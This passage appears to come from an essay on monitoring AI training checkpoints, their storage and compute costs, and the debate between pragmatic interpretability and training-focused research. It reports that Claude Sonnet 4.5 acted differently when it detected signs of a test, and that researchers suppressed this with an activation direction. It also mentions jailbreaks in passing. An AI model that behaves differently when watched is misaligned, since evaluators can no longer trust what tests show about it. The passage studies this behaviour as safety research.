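A complete system would monitor a quantity at each checkpoint, compare it with limits set in advance, change the training if the quantity crossed those limits, and check that the change had worked. Researchers have tried each of these steps and combined them during fine-tuning to limit unwanted character traits. Barez and colleagues found no published system that does all of this at scale.

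### The cost, and the case for finished models

Storing checkpoints is not the main expense. At two bytes per weight, a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes up 13.8 gigabytes, so 154 checkpoints, the number available for each Pythia model, take about 2.1 terabytes. The same number for a 375-billion-parameter model would take about 116 terabytes. Restarting a run exactly as it was also requires the optimiser's state, which can take several times as much space. These amounts are modest for a company that can afford to train such a model.

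Analysing the checkpoints takes far more computation. Training a separate set of transcoders for each of 154 checkpoints would take more than 585,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, at the rate Ameisen and colleagues estimated for a 9-billion-parameter model. Researchers can reduce the computation by studying fewer checkpoints or by starting each sparse autoencoder from the previous one, which also makes features easier to match across checkpoints.

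Some researchers think the effort would be better spent elsewhere. In 2025, Nanda and others argued for pragmatic interpretability, which judges research by whether it helps with concrete safety problems. They don't think a full explanation of a model is necessary, and are willing to use methods that ignore its internals. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers found a direction in its activations and used it to suppress this awareness, which gave them a better idea of how the model would behave when it didn't detect a test. They did not have to explain how the awareness worked or when it had formed.

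Biderman and colleagues discuss safety pragmatism, their name for the similar view that developers should reduce harm now with fixes applied after pretraining because they cannot wait for a deeper science. They accept that such fixes are often necessary, but argue that many recurring failures, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), are a direct result of relying on them. They say research on training would add more robust methods, such as data filtering. Calling the failures a "direct result" overstates the evidence, since filtering has not reliably prevented harmful tendencies. But their point about recurring failures is a good one, because a direction found in one model may be of no use in the next, while a better training procedure could improve both.

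Hoogland defends theoretical work with a story about steam engines. After a boiler explosion killed ten people in Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended stronger iron, safety valves and pressure tests. It also called for research into the behaviour of gases, and in the following decades physicists developed thermodynamics. The story also supports the pragmatists, because engineers could fit safety valves without waiting for the theory.
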